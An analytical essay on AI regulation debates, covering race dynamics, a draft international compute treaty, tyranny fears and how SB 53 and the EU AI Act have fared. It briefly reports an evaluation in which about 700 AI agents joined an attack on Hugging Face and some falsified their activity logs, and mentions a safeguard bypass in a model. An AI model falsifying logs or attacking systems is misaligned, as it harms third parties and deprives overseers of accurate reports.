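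The new policy keeps two promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is under control. If all its competitors near the frontier can make such an argument, it will delay where necessary to match their safety. The first condition will seldom hold, because Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

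Critics replied that any company could use this reasoning at any time. In a Slate article quoted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, Ian Prasad Philbrick wrote that developers who keep working because their rivals are less conscientious create a "one-way ratchet toward greater AI risk". Each company that relaxes its rules to keep up gives the others a reason to relax theirs, and no company gains a reason to tighten them. A commenter on Karnofsky's post questioned whether a developer is still careful if it goes as fast as it can to keep up with an incautious one.

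Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Chris Painter, a director of the AI evaluation non-profit METR, found the change understandable but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect. He meant that without a fixed limit, a company can justify one small increase in risk after another.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors give the critics some theoretical support. In their model, as the University of Chicago explains, a firm that credibly commits to moving more cautiously makes its competitors slow down too, because they can go slower and still have a chance of winning. On this view, Anthropic gave up a commitment that might have made its rivals safer. Karnofsky expected at least some of those rivals to respond in the opposite way.

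Rivals have copied Anthropic's less demanding safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's, and OpenAI quickly matched its promise to give outside evaluators more access. There is less sign of rivals copying Anthropic's delay, but it is too early to tell how they will respond. Google released four new models between mid-October and November 18, 2026, before Anthropic announced the delay at the end of that month.

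AI companies have sometimes become more cautious, too. Prothom Alo reports that OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, then resumed under tighter controls. Anthropic's six-week delay came nine months after it said it could not promise to stop alone. Both companies evidently thought a short delay was an acceptable risk, even without any guarantee from their rivals. Both delays were much shorter than the years that some safeguards might take.

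### Rules that bind everyone

If the problem with stopping alone is that others carry on, the obvious remedy is to make everyone stop. Anthropic's new policy says the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably third-party oversight of all the leading developers, with national rules that are consistent across countries. Karnofsky agreed that "we can't leave this up to the companies". Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* makes the same case for domestic law. If every developer has to run the same tests, OpenAI doesn't have to worry that a delay will help Anthropic.

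A federal law could largely end the race between American companies, which are each other's closest competitors, but not the race with China. Amodei accepts that competition with China limits how far democratic countries can slow down by themselves, which is why the last step of his September plan was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement of this kind. The institute is a non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. They thought that even a joint pause by America and China would last only a couple of years before somebody else caught up, unless the two countries enforced it everywhere. Under their draft, the two would therefore lead a coalition that would try to include every country and put pressure on those that refused.

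The main limits apply to the amount of computation used to train a model. Scher and colleagues measure this in FLOP, the number of arithmetical operations:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is about a quarter of the computing power used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on R1's scale.

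To enforce the limits, the coalition would find the world's AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners used them. This is feasible because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Countries that broke the rules could face sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt a dangerous project if necessary.

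In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state is happy to pause once it knows that the other has, so inspections would solve the trust problem. If C were below 1.6, each state would want to cheat even if it knew that its rival had stopped, so an agreement would need both inspections and penalties large enough to make racing unattractive.

Limiting chips would also not be enough by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power, so a model below the limit could eventually be dangerous. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research too, and use interviews and whistleblowers to check that nobody was doing it in secret. This looks much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, since a few people can work on an algorithm without a large building or much electricity. Scher and colleagues think their plan would have worked if governments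 had adopted it at once, but they warn that new methods could weaken it and that the political will does not exist yet.

A commenter on Christiano's essay estimated in 2023 that even a strong treaty would reduce the risk only from about 60% to 50%, partly because treaties are hard to enforce. The commenter withdrew the estimate in March 2026. Other worries in that discussion still apply, namely that countries might refuse to join or pull out later, and that people could keep improving models that companies had already released to the public.

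In November 2026 Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible. Someone who agrees with him that nobody could enforce a worldwide halt, and also thinks a national one would help China, may oppose both while rating the danger very high. Scher and colleagues concede that their alternative would give up America's lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that it would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present race is more likely to end in such rule.

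## Do they fear government more than they trust it?

Some do, and fear of government is Richard Ngo's main objection to the strongest rules. But Americans who distrust government are only slightly less likely to support restricting AI. Distrust is so widespread that most people who want safety standards probably share it.

People who fear government involvement may believe that a state could use advanced AI to set up a tyranny that nobody can remove, that it could be worse than companies at aligning AI, or that it could become convinced that AI is important and build it for war.

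### Could regulation lead to tyranny?

In his reply to Tabarrok, Ngo wasn't sure how likely the strongest rules were to cause a catastrophe themselves. But he thought the risk was plausibly high enough that people with a p(doom) of 10% would disagree with people at 80% about whether to support those rules.

Suppose a worldwide licensing system would prevent nine in ten AI catastrophes but carry a 15% chance of permanent tyranny. For someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 80%, the system cuts that risk to 8%, and adding the 15% gives a total of 23%. For someone who puts it at 10%, the total rises from 10% to 16%. The first person should support the system and the second should oppose it, even though they agree on how likely it is to lead to tyranny. Both should support a milder rule, such as a disclosure law, if it prevented one catastrophe in 50 and raised the chance of tyranny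 by 0.1 percentage points.

Daniel Kokotajlo asked Ngo which rules he meant, since they would have to be dangerous and seriously advocated by people above 80%. Kokotajlo supports some kinds of regulation partly because he expects them to make totalitarianism less likely. His minimal proposal included a disclosure duty meant to make secret AGI projects impossible, so that a small group hoping to seize power with AI would lose the advantage of surprise. But the duty would have to cover the government's own projects, and officials would be tempted to exempt those on national-security grounds. Another commenter pointed out that leaving AI unregulated doesn't stop governments from building it, and that only a law could forbid it.

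A pseudonymous critic of regulation in the same discussion thread preferred extinction to "a totalitarian stagnant state". Even with that preference, someone at 80% in the example above should still want the licensing system unless tyranny is nearly five times as bad as extinction. The critic added that people who push for totalitarianism have never lived under it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, replied that he arguably had, and that his parents definitely had. He supports a pause partly because he thinks AGI itself makes totalitarianism more likely, and he wants more time to work out how to avoid that.

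The critic mainly worried about a "selective pause", in which governments and their favoured companies continue in secret while everyone else has to stop. Kokotajlo answered that most supporters of a pause want it to apply to the leading companies. But he agreed that the rules then under discussion could easily end up sparing them, and said his disillusionment about this was part of why he had left OpenAI.

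A ban that applies to everybody avoids this problem but needs far more policing. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay for Palladium magazine, Landau-Taylor (2025) objects that a lasting worldwide ban would require global surveillance. As algorithms improved, it would take less computing power to build something dangerous, so officials would have to keep lowering the limit on private computers and eventually seize machines that used to be legal. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would leave ordinary people's computers alone at first, but it faces the same problem. Someone who fears tyranny therefore has more reason to accept a short pause than an indefinite one.

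The fear also depends on the belief that AI would make tyranny last. One commenter argued that the Soviet Union might have survived with the computers of 2020, and that AI on everyone's phone would make organised protest impossible. Wei Dai was sceptical, because China still relied on markets and nobody seemed to be attempting an ambitious planned economy with modern computers. This is a good reply to the claim about the Soviet economy but not to the claim about protest, because a government can leave markets alone and still monitor everyone's phone.

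### Would governments align AI worse than companies?

Ngo gave no detailed reason for thinking so. He complained that he had seen little writing on how regulatory capture might increase the risk from AI. A commenter replied that nearly all the AI policy specialists they regularly talked to had considered how regulation could backfire, including the possibility that governments would be worse at alignment. Ngo didn't dispute this, but he wanted papers, talks or at least blog posts.

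One reason, Tabarrok suggested in the same discussion, is that companies have better incentives to think long-term than politicians do. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician near the end of a final term has no comparable asset to sell. Another commenter objected that democracy would be pointless if politicians followed only their own interests. The farm analogy also fits extinction poorly. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so the share price gives them no more reason to avoid killing everyone than to avoid bankruptcy.

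Most regulation would not put officials in charge of alignment. Under a licensing law, a company's researchers would still do the work, and the government would decide whether it was good enough. Ngo's worry applies much more to Kokotajlo's maximal proposal, a single United Nations project. Even if the American government took over AI research, Landau-Taylor thinks it would probably employ the same people. They might then do worse work because of officials' demands or deadlines, but not because they knew less.

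### Would an alarmed government build AI for war?

Landau-Taylor mainly argues that persuading the US government of AI's importance will speed up AI development. He writes that whenever the government has become convinced that a new technology was powerful, it has driven research for military purposes. Campaigners who convince it that AI is too dangerous for private companies will therefore get a military programme rather than a halt.

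He thinks they have already made this mistake with entrepreneurs. Their warnings spread the belief that superintelligence was possible and would be immensely powerful, which helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event held by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two of the movement's leaders whether raising awareness might set off a race. He recalls that both found this entirely plausible, and that neither argued the benefits of raising awareness would outweigh the risk.

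He also doubts that delay would help, because he thinks American institutions are in decline. In his view, Eisenhower's administration would have handled a world-changing technology better than Obama's, and Obama's better than Biden's. If the decline continues, a delay of five or ten years would leave a less competent government in charge when superintelligence arrives.

Landau-Taylor doesn't fear an imminent AI catastrophe, since he sees no good reason to think AGI is near, but he argues that the campaigners' strategy fails even if they are right about the danger. Several readers replied that campaigners mainly want time for alignment research, which builds up whether or not governments improve. One estimated spending at about $200 billion on AI capabilities and $0.1 billion on safety. A government that cared about both could multiply the safety budget many times over, but could hardly do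 the same for capabilities.

The point about research answers Landau-Taylor's argument about delay well. The point about budgets is weaker, because it assumes that an alarmed government would care much more about safety, and his reading of history suggests it would care about weapons. But his argument is a reason not to alarm officials, and has less to do with what a law should say. According to one reader, fear of military interest had mostly kept worried people away from government until two or three years before the essay. By 2026 there was little left to gain from keeping quiet, because the Pentagon already wanted the best models for its own purposes.

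### Libertarian principle and "apocalypse insurance"

Libertarians may also oppose regulation on principle, whatever it does to the risk. Unlike people who fear only the consequences of state power, someone who thinks the state has no right to force a company to publish anything would object to a law requiring companies to publish their safety plans, even if the law had no chance of leading to tyranny.

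Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that libertarian principles count against building superintelligence today. He starts with the saying that your right to swing your fists ends where my nose begins. If a neighbour's factory fills the air with lead dust, a libertarian can demand payment for the damage without giving up any belief in free markets. The same goes for risks. If someone takes a gamble that could do more damage than they can pay for, they keep any winnings and leave other people with the losses, which Soares considers a kind of theft. Drivers and factory owners can solve this problem by buying liability insurance.

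Ordinary insurance doesn't work for extinction, because an insurer could sell a cheap policy knowing that nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares therefore proposes "apocalypse insurance", which an AI company would pay in advance to everyone whose life it puts at risk. A company that made AI safer would owe less. People already accept tiny risks of this kind, such as a passing aeroplane crashing on them, and a strict libertarian could charge the airlines for it.

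A company charged for the risk it imposes would owe an enormous sum if that risk is anywhere near what worried people think. Charles Jones put the value of avoiding a 1% risk of death at about $100,000 per person, so a company that imposed that risk on the roughly 340 million people in the United States would owe them $34 trillion. That is about 35 times Anthropic's latest valuation as of June 2026, which was $965 billion according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Anthropic's entire value would cover a risk of only about 0.03%. If the risk were 0.01%, the figure Dean Ball gave for a violent AI takeover, the company would owe $340 billion and might be able to pay. Soares would charge far more, because he also counts the value of humanity's whole future.

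So for a libertarian who accepts this reasoning, a high p(doom) leads to restraint. A libertarian who rejects it might answer that a ban also coerces people whose work would have harmed nobody. That objection is strongest when the risk is small, because almost everyone the ban stopped would then have done no harm.

Soares doubts that anyone could run such a scheme, which would need a trusted way to estimate the risk and collect the money. He therefore supports a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI, enforced by an alliance of states. He spent years on technical research partly because he didn't expect government intervention to work, and turned to governments as a last resort when the research made little progress. He shares much of the distrust that leads other people to oppose regulation, but he thinks letting the companies continue is worse.

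### How much does distrust matter to the public?

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from mid-2023. The survey measured support for slowing AI development and for bans, such as a ban on building AI smarter than humans. It also measured how much people trusted governments, AI companies and AI systems, and how likely they thought AI was to harm them or cause human extinction.

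For each attitude, the table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with an increase of one standard deviation. The figures control for the other attitudes and for age, sex, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI.

| | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
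| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

People who distrusted government were less supportive of restrictions, but perceived risk mattered three to five times as much. The lowest possible score for trust in government was about two standard deviations below average. That much distrust would reduce support for slowing AI by about a third of a standard deviation, which is less than a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk would add.

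The effect of distrust may be even smaller. Two of the three questions on trust in government were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the scale partly measured whether people thought rules would work. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question that mentioned trust, the effect fell to 0.08 for both policies. Lundgren and Tallberg later surveyed people in seven countries and found no effect of trust in government.

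Without the controls, the relationship reverses, and people who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28). This is because they also tended to trust AI companies and to see less risk in AI. The correlation between trusting governments and trusting companies was 0.68, so most people who distrusted one distrusted the other. It was fairly unusual to distrust the state but trust private firms, as a classic libertarian would.

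These results describe the average American and can't show that distrust causes anyone to oppose a rule. Bullock and colleagues also didn't test whether worry leads to less support for restrictions among people who distrust government, which would be the most direct evidence of how the two attitudes interact.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Slightly fewer, 59%, lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

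Many of these people want regulation anyway. In September, 86% of adults told Quinnipiac they supported independent safety standards. If distrust was still as common then, at least 53% both supported the standards and lacked confidence in the government as a regulator. *Most Americans say government regulates AI 'too little,' survey shows* (Weingarten, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans, including majorities in both parties, said in a University of Pennsylvania survey that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Some people may lack confidence in the government because it has done so little.

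Confidence also depends on who is in office. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, to 61% in 2026. Among Democrats, it rose from 54% to 74%, although in 2023 they had been keener than Republicans on a federal agency for AI. A lasting objection to state power wouldn't change this much after one election. But a law usually outlasts the government that passes it, so people who trust the current president still have a reason to ask how the next one could use it.

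### Washington against Anthropic

People on every side of this argument can cite the Trump administration's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models in government work.

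The government's lawyers argued that the military couldn't rely on Anthropic because the company might cut off access over its "ideological" views. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that officials were meanwhile working out how to adopt Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, against cyber threats.

Anthropic sued, and two courts disagreed about the government's motives. The Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a California court ruled that the Pentagon's use of one was invalid and an unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic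 From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority saw no connection with the company's advocacy and concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term. Anthropic has challenged that ruling.

For people who fear tyranny, the terms of the dispute matter more than the motive. A government penalised a company for refusing to let it use AI for mass surveillance of its own citizens. One could conclude that AI is safer in private hands because a company can refuse, but a refusal protects people only while the company can withstand the pressure and no competitor accepts the same terms. A law restricting the government's own use of AI would protect them more reliably.

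The other clash came on June 12, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check everybody's citizenship, so it cut off all users. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It considered the flaw minor and said that other public models could do the same things without a bypass. The department later withdrew the controls, and users regained access to both models on July 1.

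David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, defended the order. He said that a trusted partner had found the flaw, that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the order had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. Few others thought the government had handled the matter well. Adam Thierer, who generally opposes AI regulation, called the order outrageous and saw it as part of the growing centralisation of control over advanced computing. Ball called the order "cartoonish" and couldn't tell whether it came from hostility to Anthropic or extreme concern for national security.

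Supporters of licensing were also critical, but drew the opposite lesson. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the administration had in effect created a licensing system, and "the worst version of one", with no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Council on Foreign Relations blamed the lack of such a law for leaving officials to improvise with export controls and supply-chain rules.

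Reactions collected by Mowshowitz show that people who fear an AI catastrophe were divided over the order. Liron Shapira welcomed the precedent, however badly the government had carried out the order. Soares took it as proof that governments can act suddenly against AI companies, and so might one day ban superintelligence. Yudkowsky couldn't tell whether it would turn out well. He liked that it might discourage investors from funding ever-larger models, but disliked that it singled out one company. Mowshowitz thought it was mostly bad because it cut off America's allies and showed that officials didn't understand the technology. One pseudonymous poster wanted swift government action in the abstract, but didn't trust this government to do it sanely and thought it had escalated the global race.

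That poster comes close to combining high fear with opposition to a rule, but objects to a particular government and a particular order. Such a person could support giving the same power to a more competent government.

The June order also weakens the argument against an AI licensing law that officials would misuse it, because officials withdrew two models without such a law. They did it by letter, which a Commerce official said doesn't need the formal sign-off from other departments that an export licence does, according to S&P Global. A law could require evidence, notice and a right of appeal, but it is uncertain how much that would help. The law behind the supply-chain designation already required the Pentagon to follow certain steps before acting. The Pentagon skipped them, and the appeals court ruled that the error was harmless.

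## Do they expect regulation to fail?

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe doubt that regulation will work, but some of them campaign for it anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo thought regulatory capture might be the most likely outcome and still wanted new rules. Others with similar doubts conclude that governments should stay out, or that only a complete halt would help.

### What do politicians gain from regulating AI?

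In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the essay Kokotajlo was answering, Tabarrok argues from politicians' incentives. Most of the people an existential catastrophe would harm live in other countries or haven't been born, so they can't vote in the next election. Tabarrok expects politicians to neglect them, as he thinks politicians do over public debt and climate change. But politicians gain from stronger armed forces and from favours to small, well-organised groups. He therefore expects regulation to slow civilian AI and protect groups such as copyright holders and drivers' unions, while governments race to use AI for war, policing and propaganda.

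His example is the May 2023 Senate hearing where Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency. One senator quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested he might have been thinking of jobs. Others asked about royalties for local news organisations and for the country singer Garth Brooks.

Tabarrok gave his example of the retiring farmer in reply to a reader who objected that companies are no better, since they care only about next quarter's profit. The price of an asset reflects what it will earn in future, so its owners have a reason to care about what it earns after they sell it. This answers the charge of short-sightedness fairly well, but it doesn't cover harm to other people. If the farmer's pesticides poison a river downstream, the farm may sell for just as much.

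Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but he thinks supporters of regulation have to show that governments can reliably improve them. Another reader, Seth Herd, replied that many worried people don't need such proof, because they think the situation is so desperate that almost any change is worth a gamble. Herd didn't share that view and thought regulation might make things worse, but he wanted an analysis of what particular rules would do, not just a list of governments' faults.

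Governments have begun to regulate misalignment, in which AI systems act on their own against human interests, although Tabarrok wrote in April 2024 that none would seriously consider it. The European Union now requires developers of the most advanced models to address the risk of losing control of them, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). California's SB 53 covers some cases of models deceiving their developers. These laws don't necessarily regulate the danger well.

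### How could a well-meant rule backfire?

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn describes how regulation could backfire in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of four very short stories. The stories are not exactly predictions, and some rule each other out, but 1a3orn would expect to see more than one of these patterns if heavy regulation passed.

In the first scenario, Alice works on the safety team of an AI company. She worries that a new model has dangerous abilities that nobody has explored. Her manager orders her to drop this and fix a minor fault in how the model recognises faces, because the regulator won't approve the model until she does. Congress passed the rules before anyone had invented the technique that worries her, and officials haven't begun to update them. The rules target the wrong harm, and complying with them takes up time in which Alice might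 have found a more serious one.

How much the wasted work matters depends on whether the law also makes companies hire more people. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and a law puts 30 of them on useless paperwork, leaving 70 doing real work. If the law also forces the company to hire 50 more, 120 are doing real work, and the company is safer despite the waste. Dario Amodei has warned that barely relevant requirements can take up 95% of the work, which suggests that the waste could be much larger than in this example.

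In another story, two researchers want computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work internally. The regulator turns them down, yet approves huge training runs by leading AI companies and defence contractors, which have long-standing relationships with the government and know how to fill in the forms. One of the researchers can't understand why an agency that Congress created to reduce existential risk would do this. The other points out that he would never assume an AI would pursue a goal just because somebody built it for that purpose.

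The remaining two stories are about who ends up with the technology. In one, a frightened Congress shuts down America's AI companies, and countries that care less about safety catch up within four years. In the other, a licensing law eliminates the free models that people could run on their own computers. Everybody then has to buy from three giant companies, which come to produce more than half of everything manufactured in the United States and more or less run the country.

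That last outcome resembles regulatory capture. Mangu-Ward (2024), in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, warned that a handful of companies with billions invested and a huge head start would benefit from rules written with their help. Large companies may push for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. This would concentrate power further, but it could also make the race less dangerous, because fewer competitors meant a lower risk of catastrophe in the race models described earlier. Or large companies may weaken a rule until it hardly affects them, which would leave the risk unchanged.

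So far, there is more evidence of laws being weakened. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. New York's governor agreed to sign the state's RAISE Act only with amendments that lowered its penalties, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Neither law gives large companies much of an advantage over small ones, since the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither requires a licence, so 1a3orn's stories about permits are a much better argument against licensing than against the laws states have passed.

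### Do the historical analogies hold?

Sceptics often cite older forms of regulation that they think went wrong, and many of these cases are about delay. Delay is a failure if the technology is useful and fairly safe, but someone who fears AI may want a rule because it causes delay.

Tabarrok gives the example of nuclear technology, arguing that strict regulation left the civilian industry "worse than stagnant" while governments raced to build weapons that threaten everyone. The industry has stagnated at least in the United States, where companies have finished only a handful of reactors since the mid-1990s. But Tabarrok doesn't show how much of the stagnation came from licensing. Construction costs, cheap gas and public fear after accidents probably contributed too.

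If AI companies stagnated in the same way, many people with a high p(doom) would be delighted. The nuclear arms race is a more worrying precedent, but governments developed nuclear weapons in their own programmes, whereas the Pentagon gets its most capable AI models from private companies. Slowing those companies would slow the Pentagon too, unless the law exempted military work or the government set up its own project.

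In 2023, Mangu-Ward recalls, Altman called the nuclear regulator "a great analogy" for the AI agency he wanted, but the FDA is the more popular model. People have died because of the FDA's delays, and Katja Grace's example of strep A vaccines may be one case. The FDA has also prevented disasters. In the early 1960s it kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, off general sale in the United States.

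An AI regulator might not be able to recognise the equivalent of thalidomide. Mangu-Ward asks why politicians would find the way forward when the best technologists are struggling to. Drug companies can give a medicine to a few thousand people and count how many get ill. Nobody has a comparably reliable test for AI, and Anthropic has said that its own results were often too ambiguous to show whether a model was dangerous. A regulator could refuse every licence until someone develops a better test, but the licensing system would then amount to a pause, which Max Tegmark might welcome.

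1a3orn also mentions institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, but only in one line and without evidence. The boards spread in the United States after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. Researchers have long complained that the boards delay harmless studies. The harmful studies they prevent are much harder to count, because most are never submitted for approval. The comparison fits an AI regulator that has to approve every experiment. Even someone who wants AI to slow down should object if that regulator also delays safety research.

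Environmental review is probably the best analogy a worried sceptic can use, because the law requiring it may have worked against its own purpose. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Tabarrok and 1a3orn both complain that oil and gas projects get exemptions while similar renewable projects don't. In 2005, Congress did exempt some drilling on federal land from detailed review. But neither writer gives figures for how much clean energy the law has prevented, so they show that it can obstruct its own aims but not that it has done more harm than good.

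The analogy is also weaker for AI because avoiding a catastrophe doesn't require anyone to build more powerful AI, unless safety researchers need the newest models to make progress. Replacing fossil fuels means building an enormous number of wind farms, solar farms and power lines, so a law that slows all construction protects the old power stations. A clumsy permit system for AI would delay useful research, but also the dangerous work.

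### How have existing AI laws performed?

California's SB 53, the oldest American law on the most powerful AI models, took effect on January 1, 2026, and has been in force for less than a year. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

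The first accusation of a violation came within six weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards that its own plan required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it required the safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure this. The group's founder thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

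One weakness of letting companies write their own rules is that a company can decide for itself what any vague wording meant. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent", whereas managing catastrophic risk would require verified compliance.

The more serious test was the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July. About 700 agents joined the attack, and some falsified parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At a hearing in August, a state official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law covers deaths, injuries and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, but only outside an evaluation, and these agents were being evaluated. The committee's chair said it was unclear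 whether any company was complying with the law.

Legislators had listed the incidents they expected, but the list didn't include the first big one. That is very close to what Amodei and 1a3orn had feared. But supporters of stronger rules can also cite this case. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both Californian bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack if the governor hadn't vetoed it. SB 1047 would also have required outside audits. Without that requirement, OpenAI chose which investigators to let in, and they agreed to look at only 18 days and not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

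In November California sued OpenAI over the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim is specific to AI. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the attorney general wrote that OpenAI's lack of transparency made it impossible to know the full extent of its violations. If he is right, a transparency law had been in force for ten months without giving the state the information it needed.

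SB 53's defenders see it mainly as a way to learn. Singer and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that governments may lock in useless rules if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. They argue that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, although they want the state to get better information about serious incidents. The law also provides for a yearly review to recommend updates, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to dangerous behaviour during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

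Legislators may not be able to make such corrections quickly enough. In September the legislators who wrote the Californian, New York and Illinois laws jointly asked companies to negotiate a voluntary safety pact, though they still wanted legislation. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their reason, that progress in AI was likely to "exceed the current speed of government action".

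New York's RAISE Act has no results to judge yet, because it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, but National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* notes that they don't begin until 2028.

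The European Union's AI Act is stronger on paper. Its duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, began in August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. One of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act complained that the office learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to the Chinese-language report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

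The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that one set was about safety and security and went to developers that the Commission hasn't named. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, partly so that copyright holders could check whether the companies had used their work. The second set seems to fit Tabarrok's prediction that regulators would look after copyright holders, but the office asked about safety at the same time, so there is no sign that copyright has crowded out safety.

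It is too early to say whether any of these laws has reduced the risk of a catastrophe. The leading companies had published safety plans before the laws required them, so the existence of a plan is weak evidence that the laws work. California won't publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027. There also seem to be no public figures on how much time safety researchers spend on compliance, which are needed to test Alice's story. The record so far supports the complaint that rules miss important dangers and arrive late, but gives much less support to the claim that they make AI more dangerous.

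### When ordinary regulation seems too weak

Some people with the highest risk estimates agree with much of this criticism and conclude that governments should halt AI development. One supporter of an international pause doubts that governments would regulate AI well, and prefers a pause because officials would need less technical skill to run it. Kokotajlo similarly wrote in 2024 that complicated rules are easier to corrupt and a pause is harder for companies to capture, although he thought companies were too powerful to let one happen.

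Others think the alignment problem may be too hard for any normal amount of regulation, even if regulators had excellent advisers. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, a safety plan or an audit can only record that fact. One person who takes this view argues that society is tolerating a risk from AI at least 1,000 times higher than it accepts from nuclear power, and that any sane regulator would immediately ban attempts to build superintelligence. The draft international agreement described earlier is meant for people who reason this way.

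People who reject a regulation as too weak can look like opponents of regulation. Suppose 45 members of a legislature want no rules for AI, 40 want licensing and 15 want a ban. Licensing passes by 55 to 45 if the 15 accept it as better than nothing, but fails by 60 to 40 if they reject it as inadequate. The record would then show 60 votes against regulating AI. A poll has the same problem if its only question is whether people support a particular bill. A few of the 9% who told Quinnipiac they opposed safety standards may have wanted something much stricter.

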